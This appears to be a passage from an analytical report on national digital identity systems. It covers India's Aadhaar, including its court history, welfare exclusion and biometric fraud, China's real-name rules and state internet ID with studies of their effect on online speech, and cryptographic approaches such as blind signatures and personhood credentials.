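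A bank or ration shop checks a customer by sending UIDAI the customer's Aadhaar number along with a fingerprint, an iris scan, a picture of the face or a one-time code from the customer's phone. UIDAI compares this with the record under that number and answers yes or no. A fuller version of the check also returns the customer's name, address and photograph. The yes-or-no check is a form of authentication, but it still leaves a record tied to a legal identity because each number belongs to a known person.

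UIDAI logs the time of each check, the organisation that requested it and the result, but not the purpose. It used to keep these logs for five years, but since 2018 the limit has been six months. The organisations that request checks keep their own logs for longer. Privacy International's *Initial analysis of Indian Supreme Court decision on Aadhaar* describes such a log as "a map of a human's life", since it can show every bank account, clinic visit and benefit payment. Leaving out the purpose protects people only a little, because the organisation's identity can reveal it, as when a cancer hospital requests a check.

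UIDAI's chair, Neelkanth Mishra, said in September 2026 that the system handled 100 million checks a day and was preparing for 250 to 300 million (Kanchwala, 2026, *Instead Of Humans Trying To Authenticate, They May Delegate It To Agents*). That is about two checks a month for each number issued, which would rise to five or six at the planned volume.

### Expansion and retreat since 2010

| Date | What changed | Direction |
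|---|---|---|
| 2010 | UIDAI issues the first numbers; enrolment is voluntary | Launch |
| 2013–2015 | The Supreme Court limits compulsory use in interim orders | Retreat |
| 2016 | The Aadhaar Act lets the government require the number for benefits | Expansion |
| 2017 | The government orders people to link it to tax records, bank accounts and phones | Expansion |
| 2018 | The Supreme Court allows the welfare and tax requirements and strikes down those for banks and phones | Retreat |
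| 2019 | An amendment lets banks and phone companies offer Aadhaar checks as an option | Return |
| 2025 | New rules let many other private companies apply to use the checks | Return, then expansion |
| January 2026 | A new app supports checks at hotels, cinemas and hospitals | Expansion, with less data shared each time |
| September–October 2026 | Subsidised cooking gas, employee insurance and Delhi's electricity subsidy require Aadhaar | Expansion |

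Aadhaar had no law of its own for its first six years. K.S. Puttaswamy, a retired judge, asked the Supreme Court in 2012 to scrap it, and 29 other petitions eventually joined his. *Questions of Fact* (2018), from the French research institute Ifri, counts up to five interim orders between 2013 and 2015 that nobody should suffer for lacking a number and that only a few schemes could use it. In August 2015, the court allowed Aadhaar only for subsidised food and cooking fuel, but two months later it added pensions, a public jobs programme, a scheme for basic bank accounts and the employees' retirement fund.

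Parliament passed the Aadhaar Act in March 2016. The government lacked a majority in the upper house, but it had classed the act as a money bill, which the upper house couldn't block. By April, a billion people had Aadhaar numbers, so most holders had enrolled before any law could require it. Many, though, had already heard that they would need Aadhaar to get their rations or gas.

After that, the government quickly made Aadhaar compulsory for more purposes. In *No Aadhaar, no service*, SFLC.in (2017), a digital rights legal group, describes a burst of government notices in the first months of 2017 that required Aadhaar for schemes providing essentials. The government also told people to link Aadhaar to their tax numbers, bank accounts and phones. It presented the phone order as a response to a Supreme Court ruling, but in April 2018 the judges pointed out that they had never ordered this.

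### What the Supreme Court allowed

In September 2018, after 38 days of hearings, the Supreme Court upheld the Aadhaar Act by four votes to one. Justice A.K. Sikri wrote for three of the judges and Justice Ashok Bhushan concurred separately, according to Supreme Court Observer's *Aadhaar Review*. The majority let the government keep requiring Aadhaar for welfare, reasoning that better-targeted benefits help poor people live in dignity. Bhushan held that privacy could not take precedence over the right to life, which includes access to food and shelter, as Frontline's *Rights at stake* reports. The court also let the tax requirement stand, according to Firstpost's live coverage (2018).

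The majority struck down much of the rest, including the open-ended private use allowed by Section 57 of the Act, which had let "any body corporate or person" use Aadhaar to establish identity. It also struck down the duty to link bank accounts and phones, and ruled that schools could not insist on Aadhaar for admission. Children whose parents had enrolled them could leave the system at 18. According to People's Archive of Rural India's *Justice K.S. Puttaswamy (Retd.) and another versus Union of India and others*, a summary of the judgment, the court also removed a power to disclose data for national security on a senior official's order. The same ruling set the six-month limit on logs and banned collecting data about the circumstances of each check.

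Justice D.Y. Chandrachud dissented and would have struck down the whole Act. He called its passage as a money bill a "fraud on the constitution", according to Global Voices' *Despite proven flaws, India's biometric ID scheme was upheld* (2018). He also objected that Aadhaar reduces a person's many identities to "a single identity of a 12-digit number". Seven parties asked the court to reconsider, but it refused in 2021, and Chandrachud dissented again.

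The tax requirement has proved more important than it may have seemed at the time, because it also affects banking. Indians need a tax number for large transactions, and most people who open a full bank account give one to the bank. Since mid-2023, tax numbers not linked to Aadhaar have been inoperative, with a few exemptions. Someone who exercises the right not to show Aadhaar to a bank will therefore usually still provide a number that the government has already matched to Aadhaar.

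### Private companies return

In 2019, Parliament amended the Act so that banks and phone companies could offer Aadhaar checks to customers who agreed to them. A company may not refuse service to anyone who prefers to use another document. The amendment also restored the power to order disclosure for national security. It raised the rank of the official who can give the order but did not adopt the court's suggestion to require a judge's approval. Children gained the right to cancel their Aadhaar numbers, but adults still have no general right to do so.

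On January 31, 2025, the government opened Aadhaar checks to private companies in fields such as e-commerce, travel, hospitality and health. The Ministry of Electronics & IT's *Notification of Aadhaar Authentication for Good Governance* (2025) gives innovation and "ease of living" as reasons. The change only partly restores what the court ended in 2018, although the law firm King Stubb & Kasiva's *Government Amends Norms to Restore Aadhaar Verification Process for Private Entities* treats it as a restoration. Section 57 allowed any company to build Aadhaar into a contract, whereas a company now needs the government's approval for a stated purpose and the customer's consent. But "ease of living" could describe almost any purpose, so the limit depends on how often officials refuse approval.

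The app that UIDAI launched in January 2026 is meant to let people reveal less about themselves. Hotels have long photocopied guests' Aadhaar cards, and many organisations still keep such copies although the Act forbids it. In the app, a guest scans the hotel's code and chooses which details to share, and a cinema can confirm that a customer is old enough without seeing an address. UIDAI's *New Aadhaar App Dedicated to the Nation* also lists hospital visitors and gig workers among the people the app could be used to check. These checks are offline. The business verifies data signed by UIDAI instead of querying the central database, so UIDAI need not receive a record of each check. Mondaq's *Aadhaar authentication and offline verification amendment rules* describes an offline face check that compares the customer with a photograph stored in the app.

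This should be welcome to anyone worried about the six-month logs. But a check that costs little and reveals little is also easy to demand where nobody asked for identification before. Only 300 organisations had signed up for offline checks by November 2026, according to Daily Pioneer's *UIDAI onboards 300 offline verification seeking entities* (2026), so it is too early to say whether these checks will mostly replace photocopies or mostly add identification requirements where there were none. Mishra expects the app's growth to lead to further growth. It had close to 60 million downloads in September, and he said that at such numbers businesses "automatically start" wanting to build Aadhaar into their own services. He wants it to become infrastructure that people don't notice.

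### The price of refusing

Since October 1, 2026, households have needed a one-time biometric Aadhaar check to keep buying cooking gas at the subsidised price. Those who decline can still buy gas, but they pay the market price and receive smaller cylinders, subject to local availability. The subsidy was worth about 210 rupees (a little over $2) per standard cylinder in September, according to IANS's *Aadhaar authentication mandatory for subsidised LPG refills from Oct 1* (2026). A household that used one cylinder a month would therefore pay about 2,500 rupees more a year if it declined the check. Almost 90 percent of customers, about 274 million, had completed the check before the rule took effect, after a publicity campaign that had run since 2023.

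*Aadhaar biometrics rule for subsidies effectively makes India's digital ID mandatory* (Burt, 2026) is probably right about low-income families. A well-off family can give up the subsidy to keep its privacy, although it will still need Aadhaar for its taxes.

Two weeks later, the Delhi government made Aadhaar a condition of its electricity subsidy so it could identify beneficiaries and target the money better, according to Hindustan Times' *Aadhaar proof mandatory for Delhi power subsidy beneficiaries* (2026). In September, the labour ministry had announced the same condition for the state insurance scheme that covers lower-paid employees, according to IANS's *ESIC makes Aadhaar linking mandatory for beneficiaries to access benefits* (2026).

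A less strict requirement came in an October notice that made Aadhaar necessary for a children's scholarship but said no child would lose the money because a check fails or the child has no number. In those cases, officials must accept other documents, according to The Indian Awaaz's *Govt makes Aadhaar mandatory for Children Scheme of PM CARES* (2026). How much such a clause protects people depends on whether officials know about it and are willing to do the extra work.

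### What Indians have gained

Aadhaar's defenders can point to benefits for ordinary people and businesses as well as officials. A villager whose only document was a local ration card had little proof of identity to show a bank in a distant city, but Aadhaar works in both places. A migrant worker can now collect subsidised grain far from home because a shop in any state can check the number. Banks and phone companies can verify a new customer in minutes without paper. Kanchwala reports that Jitendra Gupta, who founded the financial-technology company Jupiter, calls Aadhaar "one of the biggest boons" for his industry.

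The share of Indian adults with a bank account rose from 35 percent in 2011 to about 80 percent in 2017. Aadhaar made accounts cheaper to open, but from 2014 the government was also pressing banks to open free ones. Nearly half of all accounts had gone unused in the year before the 2017 survey. At first, Aadhaar also brought few undocumented people into the system. According to figures UIDAI released in 2015, only about 0.03 percent of enrolments had used the procedure for people with no other papers.

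Claims about money saved are weaker still. The government once credited Aadhaar-linked payments with enormous savings on cooking gas. India's national auditor found that cheaper oil accounted for more than nine-tenths of the fall in the subsidy bill in 2015. The rest came from removing duplicate customers and persuading richer ones to give up the subsidy.

The best evidence that biometric checks can help the poor comes from a different system, in the southern state of Andhra Pradesh. The state issued its own biometric smartcards to people who received pensions or wages from the public jobs programme. *Building State Capacity* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2016) evaluated the cards in an experiment that covered 157 subdistricts and 19 million people and randomised which places got them first. Jobs-programme payments arrived faster and more predictably, and less money went missing.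 The time workers saved was alone worth as much as the system cost, and access to the programme did not decline. The state continued to pay people who had no card, which probably helps explain why so few lost out.

### The Jharkhand experiment

The same economists tested Aadhaar itself in Jharkhand, one of India's poorest states. Shops there sell subsidised grain to poor families, and some shopkeepers divert part of it to the black market. The state wanted a member of each family to confirm the family's identity by fingerprint at every purchase. It let the researchers randomise the order in which 132 subdistricts, with about 15 million beneficiaries, introduced the requirement, so they could compare places that had it with similar places that did not yet have it.

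The fingerprint check on its own did not reduce theft, and it made buying grain slightly more troublesome for the average family. Nearly one in four families had not linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card beforehand, and the value of the food these families received fell by about 10 percent. One likely reason theft continued is that a fingerprint shows who came to the shop but not how much grain they received, so a shopkeeper can take the print, record a full ration and hand over less.

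In mid-2017, Jharkhand began using the new sales records to decide how much grain to deliver. Suppose a shop receives 100 sacks a month and the shopkeeper steals 20 of them. After six months, the records show 120 unsold sacks, so the state skips a delivery. But those sacks are gone, and customers go without grain that month. Theft fell substantially under this policy, but between about a fifth and a third of the cut in deliveries came out of what families received. The state suspended the policy after a few months. The evidence on this policy is weaker than the randomised evidence because the policy started everywhere at once.

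In the published version of the study, *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025) conclude that corruption fell but that 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to benefits at some point during the reforms. Some had lost their ration cards. Between 2016 and 2018, the state cancelled cards that it said belonged to "ghosts", people who didn't exist or had no right to the grain. The Wire reported that a survey by the same team found that close to 88 percent of the cancelled cards had belonged to genuine households. In September 2017, an 11-year-old girl named Santoshi Kumari died in Jharkhand after her family lost its ration card because the card was not linked to Aadhaar. Activists said she had starved, while officials blamed malaria.

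In *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, the economist Jean Drèze and his co-authors object to an earlier summary of these findings, arguing that the brief period of reduced deliveries doesn't change the basic diagnosis of "pain without gain". Muralidharan and his colleagues defended their account. Their own results support Drèze on the fingerprint requirement, the part they randomised. But Muralidharan's team has a point on the wider question, since the reduced deliveries did cut theft and depended on sales records that were harder to fake. A more patient government might have written off the missing stock and started counting from zero. In a later review of their work in both states, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar put safeguards first among five recommendations for biometric welfare programmes.

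### Copied fingerprints

The Aadhaar-enabled Payment System lets people without a nearby bank branch withdraw cash from a local agent who has a handheld scanner. The customer names a bank and gives an Aadhaar number and a fingerprint. The customer doesn't need a card, PIN or phone, which helps people who can't read or don't own a phone.

Anyone with a person's Aadhaar number and a copy of their fingerprint can also empty that person's bank account a little at a time. Criminals found both in property deeds, which buyers and sellers sign with a thumbprint and which some state registries had put online. They copied the prints in silicone and withdrew money through dishonest or careless agents. Many victims had never used the payment system and didn't know their bank had switched it on. India's cybercrime coordination centre attributed about 11 percent of the online financial fraud originating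 in the country in 2023 to this method.

UIDAI has responded with software meant to tell a living finger from a copy, and with a lock that blocks all biometric checks until the holder lifts it. Biometric Update's *UIDAI shifts Aadhaar users to new app with selective data sharing* reports that the lock is now part of the new Aadhaar app. However, the people who depend most on fingerprint payments are the least likely to have a smartphone to run the app. Since January 2026, the central bank has required banks to vet the agents more carefully, so the fraud has led to closer identification of the people who operate the scanners.

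### A ratchet that started without AI

Aadhaar supports much of the premise that optional identification becomes compulsory. Refusing it has become harder as more benefits require it, and the requirements fall hardest on the people who most need those benefits. India has also kept some real limits. Eight years after the judgment, phone companies must still accept other documents, and schools can't legally turn a child away for lacking a number. Opponents won those limits only after six years of litigation, and the government had enrolled a billion people before the court's final ruling. The government kept the database each time it retreated, which made it much easier to bring requirements back later.

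Generative AI can't have started this, because by 2017 nearly everyone had enrolled and the government had ordered people to link Aadhaar to their tax records, bank accounts and phone numbers. Officials wanted to stop money laundering, tax evasion and theft from welfare programmes. Their reasons in 2026 are much the same. The petroleum ministry says the gas rule will remove duplicate connections and stop businesses burning fuel meant for households, and Delhi wants to target its electricity subsidy.

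AI fraud now comes up mainly when officials discuss how to protect Aadhaar. In June, the Home Ministry warned that criminals were using deepfakes and synthetic identities to attack financial and digital systems (IANS, *AI deepfakes emerging as new threat to financial systems, warns Centre*, 2026). Mishra calls the use of AI against Aadhaar fraud a "cat-and-mouse game" (Rediff, *How UIDAI Is Using AI To Outsmart Aadhaar Fraudsters*, 2026). In September, UIDAI released a kit that lets banks and government departments put Aadhaar face checks inside their own apps, using AI to look for signs of a fake face (IANS, *UIDAI launches Aadhaar Face Authentication SDK and Sandbox*, 2026). The kit also makes it easier for many more services to request face checks.

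## China's real-name rules and internet ID

China's government began requiring internet users to identify themselves through local rules in 2009, but only in the 2020s did it offer them an optional official ID for the purpose. India's government, by contrast, won people over to Aadhaar before requiring them to provide the number. Because China was censoring the internet long before anyone had to register, it is hard to tell what identification added.

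### Seventeen years of rules

A real-name rule requires a service to know its users' legal identities, even if other users see only a nickname. From 2009, Chinese city governments told internet companies to collect users' names for bulletin boards, instant messaging, microblogs and online games, according to *China's Draft Internet ID Measure Threatens to Tighten Online Censorship* (2025), a briefing by the Network of Chinese Human Rights Defenders (CHRD) and the free-speech group ARTICLE 19.

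Beijing's microblog rules of December 2011 come closest to today's worry about fake people. *Chinese Authorities Implement Real Name Microblog Regulations* (2012), by the US Congressional-Executive Commission on China, reports that the rules required platforms to prevent fake accounts, and that a city official said they would make microblogs more credible. But the rules also banned posts that spread rumours, undermined social stability or called for illegal demonstrations. They followed a train collision in Wenzhou and a school bus crash in Gansu, after which microbloggers had criticised officials for corruption and secrecy. Wang Chen, then China's chief internet regulator, wanted to combat "irrational voices and negative public opinion", as The Christian Science Monitor's *Weibos* reports, so fake accounts were probably not his main concern.

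From March 16, 2012, microbloggers in Beijing and Guangdong who hadn't registered under their real names could read posts but not write them. The national legislature extended the registration requirement nationwide that December. The table lists the main reason officials gave for each step.

| Step | What changed | Main official reason | Was fraud a stated reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local rules, from 2009 | Companies collect users' names | In Beijing: credible microblogs and users' interests | No, though platforms had to prevent fake accounts |
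| National decision, December 2012 | Companies must verify anyone who gets internet access, a phone line or a place to post | Information security, citizens' rights, national security | Not in the statement of purpose |
| Phone rules, 2013 | Every new phone number requires an identity document | Information security and an orderly phone market | Not in the statement of purpose |
| Cybersecurity Law, in force June 2017 | A single law covers most online services | Network security, sovereignty in cyberspace, the public interest | Not in the statement of purpose |
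| Anti-fraud law, in force December 2022 | Stricter checks on phone cards, bank accounts and online accounts | Phone and online fraud | Yes |
| Internet ID, in force July 15, 2025 | People may identify themselves through a police app | Protecting personal data, supporting the digital economy | Only indirectly, by citing the anti-fraud law |
| Distributed digital identity, from March 1, 2027 | People may get an ID that works across many sectors | A national blockchain network and IDs that different platforms recognise | No |

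AI impersonation does not appear in any of these official reasons. The anti-fraud law is the only step aimed mainly at fraud, and the legislature passed it in September 2022, almost three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The law did help advance the internet ID. The Ministry of Public Security's explanatory note on the 2024 draft lists it among four laws that call for a trusted online identity system. But fraud at most sped up the system's development. The ministry had already filed patents for such a system in 2015 and 2016, according to the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and politics.

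China has also added to its reasons for the internet ID. The 2024 draft rules cited four laws as their basis. The final version added the law on protecting minors and allowed the ministry's system to report to platforms whether a user is a child.

A few rules also made identity visible to other users. In 2022 Weibo, China's largest microblogging site, began showing where each user was posting from. The next year it told users with more than a million followers to display their real names, and said the rule would later extend to those with more than half a million, as Global Voices' *New policy requires Chinese influencers to display their personal information on Weibo* (2023) reports.

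### How the internet ID works

China's Ministry of Public Security runs both the police and the internet ID. To enrol, a person downloads the ministry's app, uses their phone to read the chip in their identity card, and scans their face. Tsinghua University's guide to real-name authentication, for people who log in to university accounts with the ID, advises anyone whose phone can't read the chip to borrow a friend's. To link the ID to their university account, users must follow the app's instructions to blink, turn their head and open their mouth, which makes it harder to pass the face check with a photograph.

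The ministry then issues a web number, a string of ten letters and digits that never changes. Anyone can read the holder's birth date, sex and place of registration from a Chinese identity card number, but the web number looks random, as the Tsinghua professor Zheng Fang explains in Huanqiu's *What Is National Network Identity Authentication?*. The person also gets a web certificate, a credential they present when they log in, for example as a QR code.

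When someone uses the ID to verify a Weibo account, Weibo sends the request to the ministry's system, which checks the credential and replies. Under the *Measures for the National Network Identity Authentication Public Service* (2025), which govern the ID, Weibo should learn only whether the check succeeded, unless another law requires it to keep the user's details. In that case, the ministry may send the minimum necessary, with the user's consent. Weibo may not also ask for a name or card number unless the law provides for it or the user agrees.

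The ministry can match the web number to a name because it issued the number after reading the person's card. Its system stores the card number, photograph and other details, according to CHRD and ARTICLE 19. Since each check passes through that system, the ministry could also record who logged in where and when. *China Introduces National Cyber ID Amid Privacy Concerns* (Lemos, 2025) reports that when the service started, Shane Yi of CHRD complained that the government hadn't explained how the system was built or what would prevent misuse. The rules allow the ministry to collect only what identification requires, but they set no maximum period for keeping records, whereas India's Supreme Court limited Aadhaar's central logs to six months. The Chinese rules also excuse the ministry from telling people how it handles their data if another law requires secrecy.

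### Less data for companies

The Ministry of Public Security justifies the internet ID by promising that it will stop platforms from using the real-name rules as a pretext for collecting more personal data than they need. The rules helped to create this problem by requiring every app to verify its users, which gave companies a reason to collect names, card numbers or faces. Many companies guarded this data badly. In 2020, hackers obtained the details of more than 500 million people through Weibo, according to the China Media Project.

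Lin Wei, the president of a law university in Chongqing, claimed in 2025 that the 67 sites and apps then using the service were collecting 89 percent less personal information. The ministry reportedly published the article containing this claim, so the precise figure deserves little weight. Some reduction is plausible, though, because a site that receives only a yes or no holds less data for hackers to steal. This might also reduce impersonation a little by leaving scammers fewer leaked details to use.

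Critics reply that the data still exists. "Basically, they're just switching the holder of data," Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China told Lemos. A central store is also a more valuable target, and hackers broke into the Shanghai police's database in 2022. Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua, said people had already given their details to hundreds of apps, so the new system came too late to protect much.

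Whether the change is an improvement depends on whom a person fears. Schaefer observes that many Chinese citizens expect the state to protect them from hackers and marketers, and don't see it as a threat. Someone plagued by scam calls may reasonably welcome the ID. A dissident loses less than it may seem, because the police could already trace an account through its phone number, though the internet ID could save them that step.

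CHRD and ARTICLE 19 worry more that the ministry could cancel someone's web certificate. A person banned from Weibo can still use other apps. The two groups describe a scenario in which the certificate has become the only way to log in, so cancelling it would shut a person out of every app. The 2025 rules don't provide for such a punishment, and they require platforms to give equal treatment to users who verify themselves in other ways, so the threat depends on how long those other ways last. Cutting off someone's phone number would already do similar damage, since so many Chinese accounts depend on one.

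### Forty million volunteers

The internet ID is officially voluntary, and government agencies must keep other ways for people to prove who they are. But experts warned before the launch that it could become compulsory in practice, according to Caixin's *China Stresses Soon-to-Launch National Digital ID Will Be Voluntary* (2025). The table's figures come from the ministry. Xinhua's *6 million cyberspace IDs granted in China* (2025) reported the earlier ones, and the ministry's cybersecurity bureau gave the later ones in an article marking the rules' first anniversary (2026).

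| | May 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People enrolled | 6 million | 40 million |
| App downloads | 16 million | 90 million |
| Identity checks | 12.5 million | 280 million |

China has about 1.1 billion internet users, so fewer than 4 percent had enrolled a year after the rules took effect. At the average pace of those 14 months, enrolling the rest would take more than 35 years. Fewer than half of the downloads had led to an enrolment. There had been only seven checks per enrolled person in total, whereas Aadhaar handles about two a month for every number issued. Most Chinese people evidently manage without the internet ID, so it probably hasn't become compulsory in practice yet.

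The number of places that accept it has grown much faster. By July 2026 the ministry had connected more than 530 apps, mini-programs and websites, including WeChat, Weibo, Taobao, Douyin and the six largest state-owned banks. Twenty-five laws, regulations and policy documents mentioned the service, eight of them from the previous year. Some encourage organisations to give it priority. In November, police in Chongqing added it to 38 online services, including replacing an identity card and getting a certificate of no criminal record (Wang, 2026). Zheng expects people to use it eventually wherever they now show an identity card, including on trains, in hotels and when withdrawing cash (Yangcheng Evening News, *What Are Web Numbers and Web Certificates?*, 2026).

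This could be the early stage of a ratchet, but a government might also introduce a service this way if it simply hoped people would find it convenient. The decisive sign of a ratchet would be that the other options disappeared, but the requirement to keep them is still in force.

People in China can choose how to verify their identity online, but they cannot choose to be anonymous to the state. The East is Read's *Beijing's online ID initiative ignites debate* explains that someone who declines the internet ID usually verifies an account with a phone number, which is tied to an identity card. China therefore gives little support to the premise that optional identification becomes compulsory, because online identification was already compulsory when the optional ID was introduced.

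### An identity for taxes, tickets and AI agents

The newest rules go well beyond logins. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, and ten other bodies published the *Provisions on the Interoperability and Mutual Recognition of Distributed Digital Identity* (2026) on November 27. Under them, a person holds a secret cryptographic key and a permanent identifier, to which universities, employers and government offices can issue signed credentials such as diplomas. The person can show all or part of a credential to a bank, which checks it through a blockchain, a shared record designed to make past entries very hard to alter.

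The word "distributed" fits the system's technology better than its control, because an operator authorised by the internet regulator will run the blockchain and the police will verify individual applicants. The regulator's draft, published for comment in June 2026, said only that the police would verify them. Under the final version, the police will do so through the internet ID and other channels. The voluntary internet ID thus became a way into another voluntary system, a link that was not in the draft the public saw.

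The provisions encourage links with the digital yuan, tax services, transport tickets and customs. In *China: New Digital ID Rules Deepen State Control Over Identity Online* (2026), CHRD objects that these links could make it much easier for the authorities to connect a person's money, movements and online activity, and points out that there is no independent oversight. The provisions do bar organisations that provide the identities from using records of identity checks for profiling or marketing, and from linking an identifier to a user's other accounts without need. But these limits apply to the providers, while the police have only general duties to protect data and a duty to keep complete records of the verification process for auditors.

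In its answers to reporters (2026) about why it wrote the provisions, the Cyberspace Administration cites the five-year plan, the national blockchain network and economic growth, but doesn't mention fraud. The provisions treat AI as a future user of the system, and encourage giving AI agents identities so that they can connect and work with one another. Registration begins in March 2027, so nobody can yet say how many people will volunteer or how hard it will be to refuse.

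### What registration did to posting

The best-known study of how the real-name rules affected speech covers the first months of registration on Weibo. In *Assessing Censorship on Microblogs in China*, Fu, Chan and Chau (2013) followed 166,725 users from a list of accounts with 1,000 or more followers. All of them had posted at least once in the 99 days before March 16, 2012, and 34 percent posted nothing over the next 99 days. Total posts fell for about a month and then recovered, but the fall was not statistically significant.

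Fu and colleagues then took 3,000 users from Beijing, Shanghai, Guangdong and Tianjin who had gone silent, matched each with a similar user who was still posting, and compared what the two groups had written before the deadline. Words that distinguished the silent users included "democracy", "Syria", and the names of the legislature's annual session and a police chief caught up in a political scandal. This suggests that registration mainly discouraged people who wrote about politics, although "Valentine's Day" and the English word "bed" were also on the list.

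The timing makes the result hard to interpret. On March 15, the day before the deadline, the Communist Party removed Bo Xilai, the powerful party chief of Chongqing. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that his fall would have led to more censorship. Political writers may have gone quiet or lost their accounts as a result. Many people also abandon social media accounts in any three-month period, so the 34 percent does not measure the rule's effect. Others may have wanted to register and failed. That February, Weibo's owner, Sina, said more than 40 percent of new users had failed verification, according to GISWatch, a series of reports on the internet and human rights.

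Sina's chief executive warned that registration could hurt activity on the site, so the company had a commercial reason not to enforce it too strictly. *Managing the micro-self*, based on 22 interviews with Weibo users and editors in 2012 and 2013, also stresses how much internet companies mediated between the state and users, and disputes that the government was all-powerful.

Two later studies of forums where investors discuss shares reach different conclusions. *User Anonymity and Information Quality of Social Media* compares two forums that introduced real-name checks at different times under the Cybersecurity Law. The quality of posts improved on the forum that introduced the checks first, mostly because its most active users became more careful. *The Value of Social Media Anonymity* finds that the end of anonymity lowered companies' value, made share prices less informative and was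 followed by more manipulation of earnings. Both could be right if registration makes people more careful, because they may then post fewer baseless rumours but also fewer true warnings about a company that is falsifying its accounts. Neither study measures political speech, but a similar trade-off could arise there.

Location tags expose less than real names do, since they show only a user's province or country. Officials presented them as a defence against misinformation and foreign interference, according to the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions. *User Location Disclosure Fails to Deter Overseas Criticism but Amplifies Regional Divisions* (Yang and Xu, 2025) compared comments on Weibo before and after the site suddenly extended the tags to all users in April 2022. The tags did not deter critics abroad, but people inside China became less willing to comment on other provinces'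 affairs, partly because other users now sent them hostile replies about where they came from.

### Critics and censors

Chinese authorities prosecute people for what they write online, and a registered account makes the writer easier to find. In 2024, Lao warned that "the real purpose" of the planned internet ID "is to control people's behavior on the Internet", the China Media Project reports. Weibo suspended her account, blocked searches for "national Internet ID", and permanently suspended a philosophy professor over a critical essay, according to CHRD and ARTICLE 19. These cases show little tolerance for debate about the system, but they don't show anyone using it against a critic, since Lao wrote under her own name and Weibo didn't need a web number to find her.

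China's pandemic health codes, which people had to show on their phones, are a clearer case of an identity system being misused. In June 2022, officials in the city of Zhengzhou gave red codes, meant for people at risk of carrying the virus, to more than 1,300 customers of rural banks that had frozen their savings. Some of them had planned to protest, and a red code barred its holder from travelling. After a public outcry, the authorities punished five officials. The codes gave local officials a convenient way to stop particular people from moving around, which is what Lao and others fear from the internet ID. But the punishments suggest that even in China, officials can face consequences for such abuse if enough people find out.

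The Chinese government wanted control before it required identification. Fu and colleagues describe a censorship system that was already operating when registration began. The government was blocking foreign sites, and Sina reportedly had a department of a thousand people to monitor posts. Economists have also found that Chinese police buy more facial-recognition AI after local unrest. Both the timing of registration and this finding fit a government that wanted control and kept looking for better tools. South Korea, by contrast, had a real-name law for years and remained a democracy.

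Identification may still have made that control more effective. Deleting a post removes only that post, but police who know the author's name can question the author, and other people who hear about it may decide not to write. The Stanford center cites an estimate that Weibo deletes 90 percent of sensitive posts within 24 hours. Chinese officials kept extending identification anyway, which suggests that at least some of them think it achieves something that deletion can't.

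## Proving one is human without giving a name

China's internet ID can keep a user's name from a website, but the police, who issue the ID, could still match each login to a person. Cryptographers have known since the 1980s how to make a credential that even its issuer can't trace. If such credentials work well enough, a website can keep out most fake people without anyone recording who its visitors are. Stopping this kind of impersonation would then not require tying acts to identified people.

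### Signing a token without seeing it

The cryptographer David Chaum devised the blind signature for electronic payments and published it in 1983. It works like an envelope lined with carbon paper. A clerk checks someone's papers and signs the outside of the sealed envelope, and the carbon copies the signature onto a slip inside. A website can later verify the signature on the slip, but the clerk can't tell whose slip it was because the clerk never saw it.

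In the mathematical version, the slip is a number called a token. Real systems use enormous numbers, but small ones show the method. The issuer publishes a modulus, 55, and an exponent, 3, and keeps another exponent, 27, secret. Everyone divides each result by 55 and keeps only the remainder. With these exponents, raising a number to the 27th power and then cubing the result gives back the original number. A valid signature on a token is a number whose cube is the token.

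Suppose Anna has shown the issuer her passport. She chooses 8 as her token and 3 as a random "blinding factor" to disguise it.

| Step | Who does it | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Disguise the token | Anna | 8 × 3³ = 216, which leaves 51 |
| Sign it | The issuer | 51²⁷ leaves 6 |
| Remove the disguise | Anna | 6 ÷ 3 = 2 |
| Check the signature | The website | 2³ = 8, so the signature is valid |

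Anna multiplied her token by 3³, and the issuer's secret exponent turned the 3³ back into 3, which she could divide out. The issuer saw only 51 and 6. It couldn't work out Anna's token from 51, because other tokens could have produced the same number. For example, a token of 27 with a blinding factor of 2 also gives 216, which reduces to 51. Even if the issuer kept a record of everything it signed, it would not recognise Anna's token when she spent it.

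With a modulus of 55, anyone could find the secret exponent by factoring 55 into 5 and 11, so real systems use a modulus hundreds of digits long. They also scramble each token before signing it. Otherwise a forger could pick any number as a signature and cube it to get a matching token.

A token, like a cinema ticket, admits whoever holds it. The website keeps a list of used tokens so that each works only once, but it can't tell whether two tokens came from the same person, so someone with a hundred tokens could open a hundred accounts.

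### One pseudonym per site

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Digital proofs do this with algebra, but the idea also works with physical objects. Suppose you want to convince a colour-blind friend that two otherwise identical balls have different colours. He holds them behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again, and you say whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, you could only guess, and your chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, he can be confident that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is which colour.

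Buterin (2025), in *Does digital ID have risks even if it's ZK-wrapped?*, explains how such proofs can limit each person to one account per site. Anna's phone holds a secret number. A public register contains a scrambled version of every enrolled person's secret. The scrambling uses a hash function, which always gives the same output for the same input but is practically impossible to reverse. When Anna joins a forum, her phone scrambles her secret together with the forum's name to produce her pseudonym there. The phone then proves that the pseudonym and some entry in the register come from the same secret, without revealing which entry.

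If Anna tries to open a second account, her phone can only produce the same pseudonym again, so the forum can refuse her. If it has banned her, she can't return under another name. On a dating site the same secret gives a different pseudonym, so the two sites can't find out by comparing lists that she belongs to both. Friedman and Resnick recommended much the same arrangement in 2001 to stop cheats from returning as newcomers.

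### Personhood credentials

Adler and colleagues set two requirements for a personhood credential. First, an issuer gives each person at most one credential, and holders must renew it or prove again that it is theirs, which limits theft and resale. Second, holders use a different pseudonym at each service, and neither the issuer nor the services can link those pseudonyms, even if they pool their records. The issuer does not have to be a government or use biometrics, though a state could offer a credential to everyone with a tax number.

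The idea relies on two things AI couldn't do in 2024: appear in person and break strong cryptography. Co-author Tobin South explains in MIT News' *3 Questions* that "AIs can't turn up at the DMV," the American driving-licence office. The second assumption is less certain now that AI is much better at mathematics, so any such system should be able to replace its cryptography quickly.

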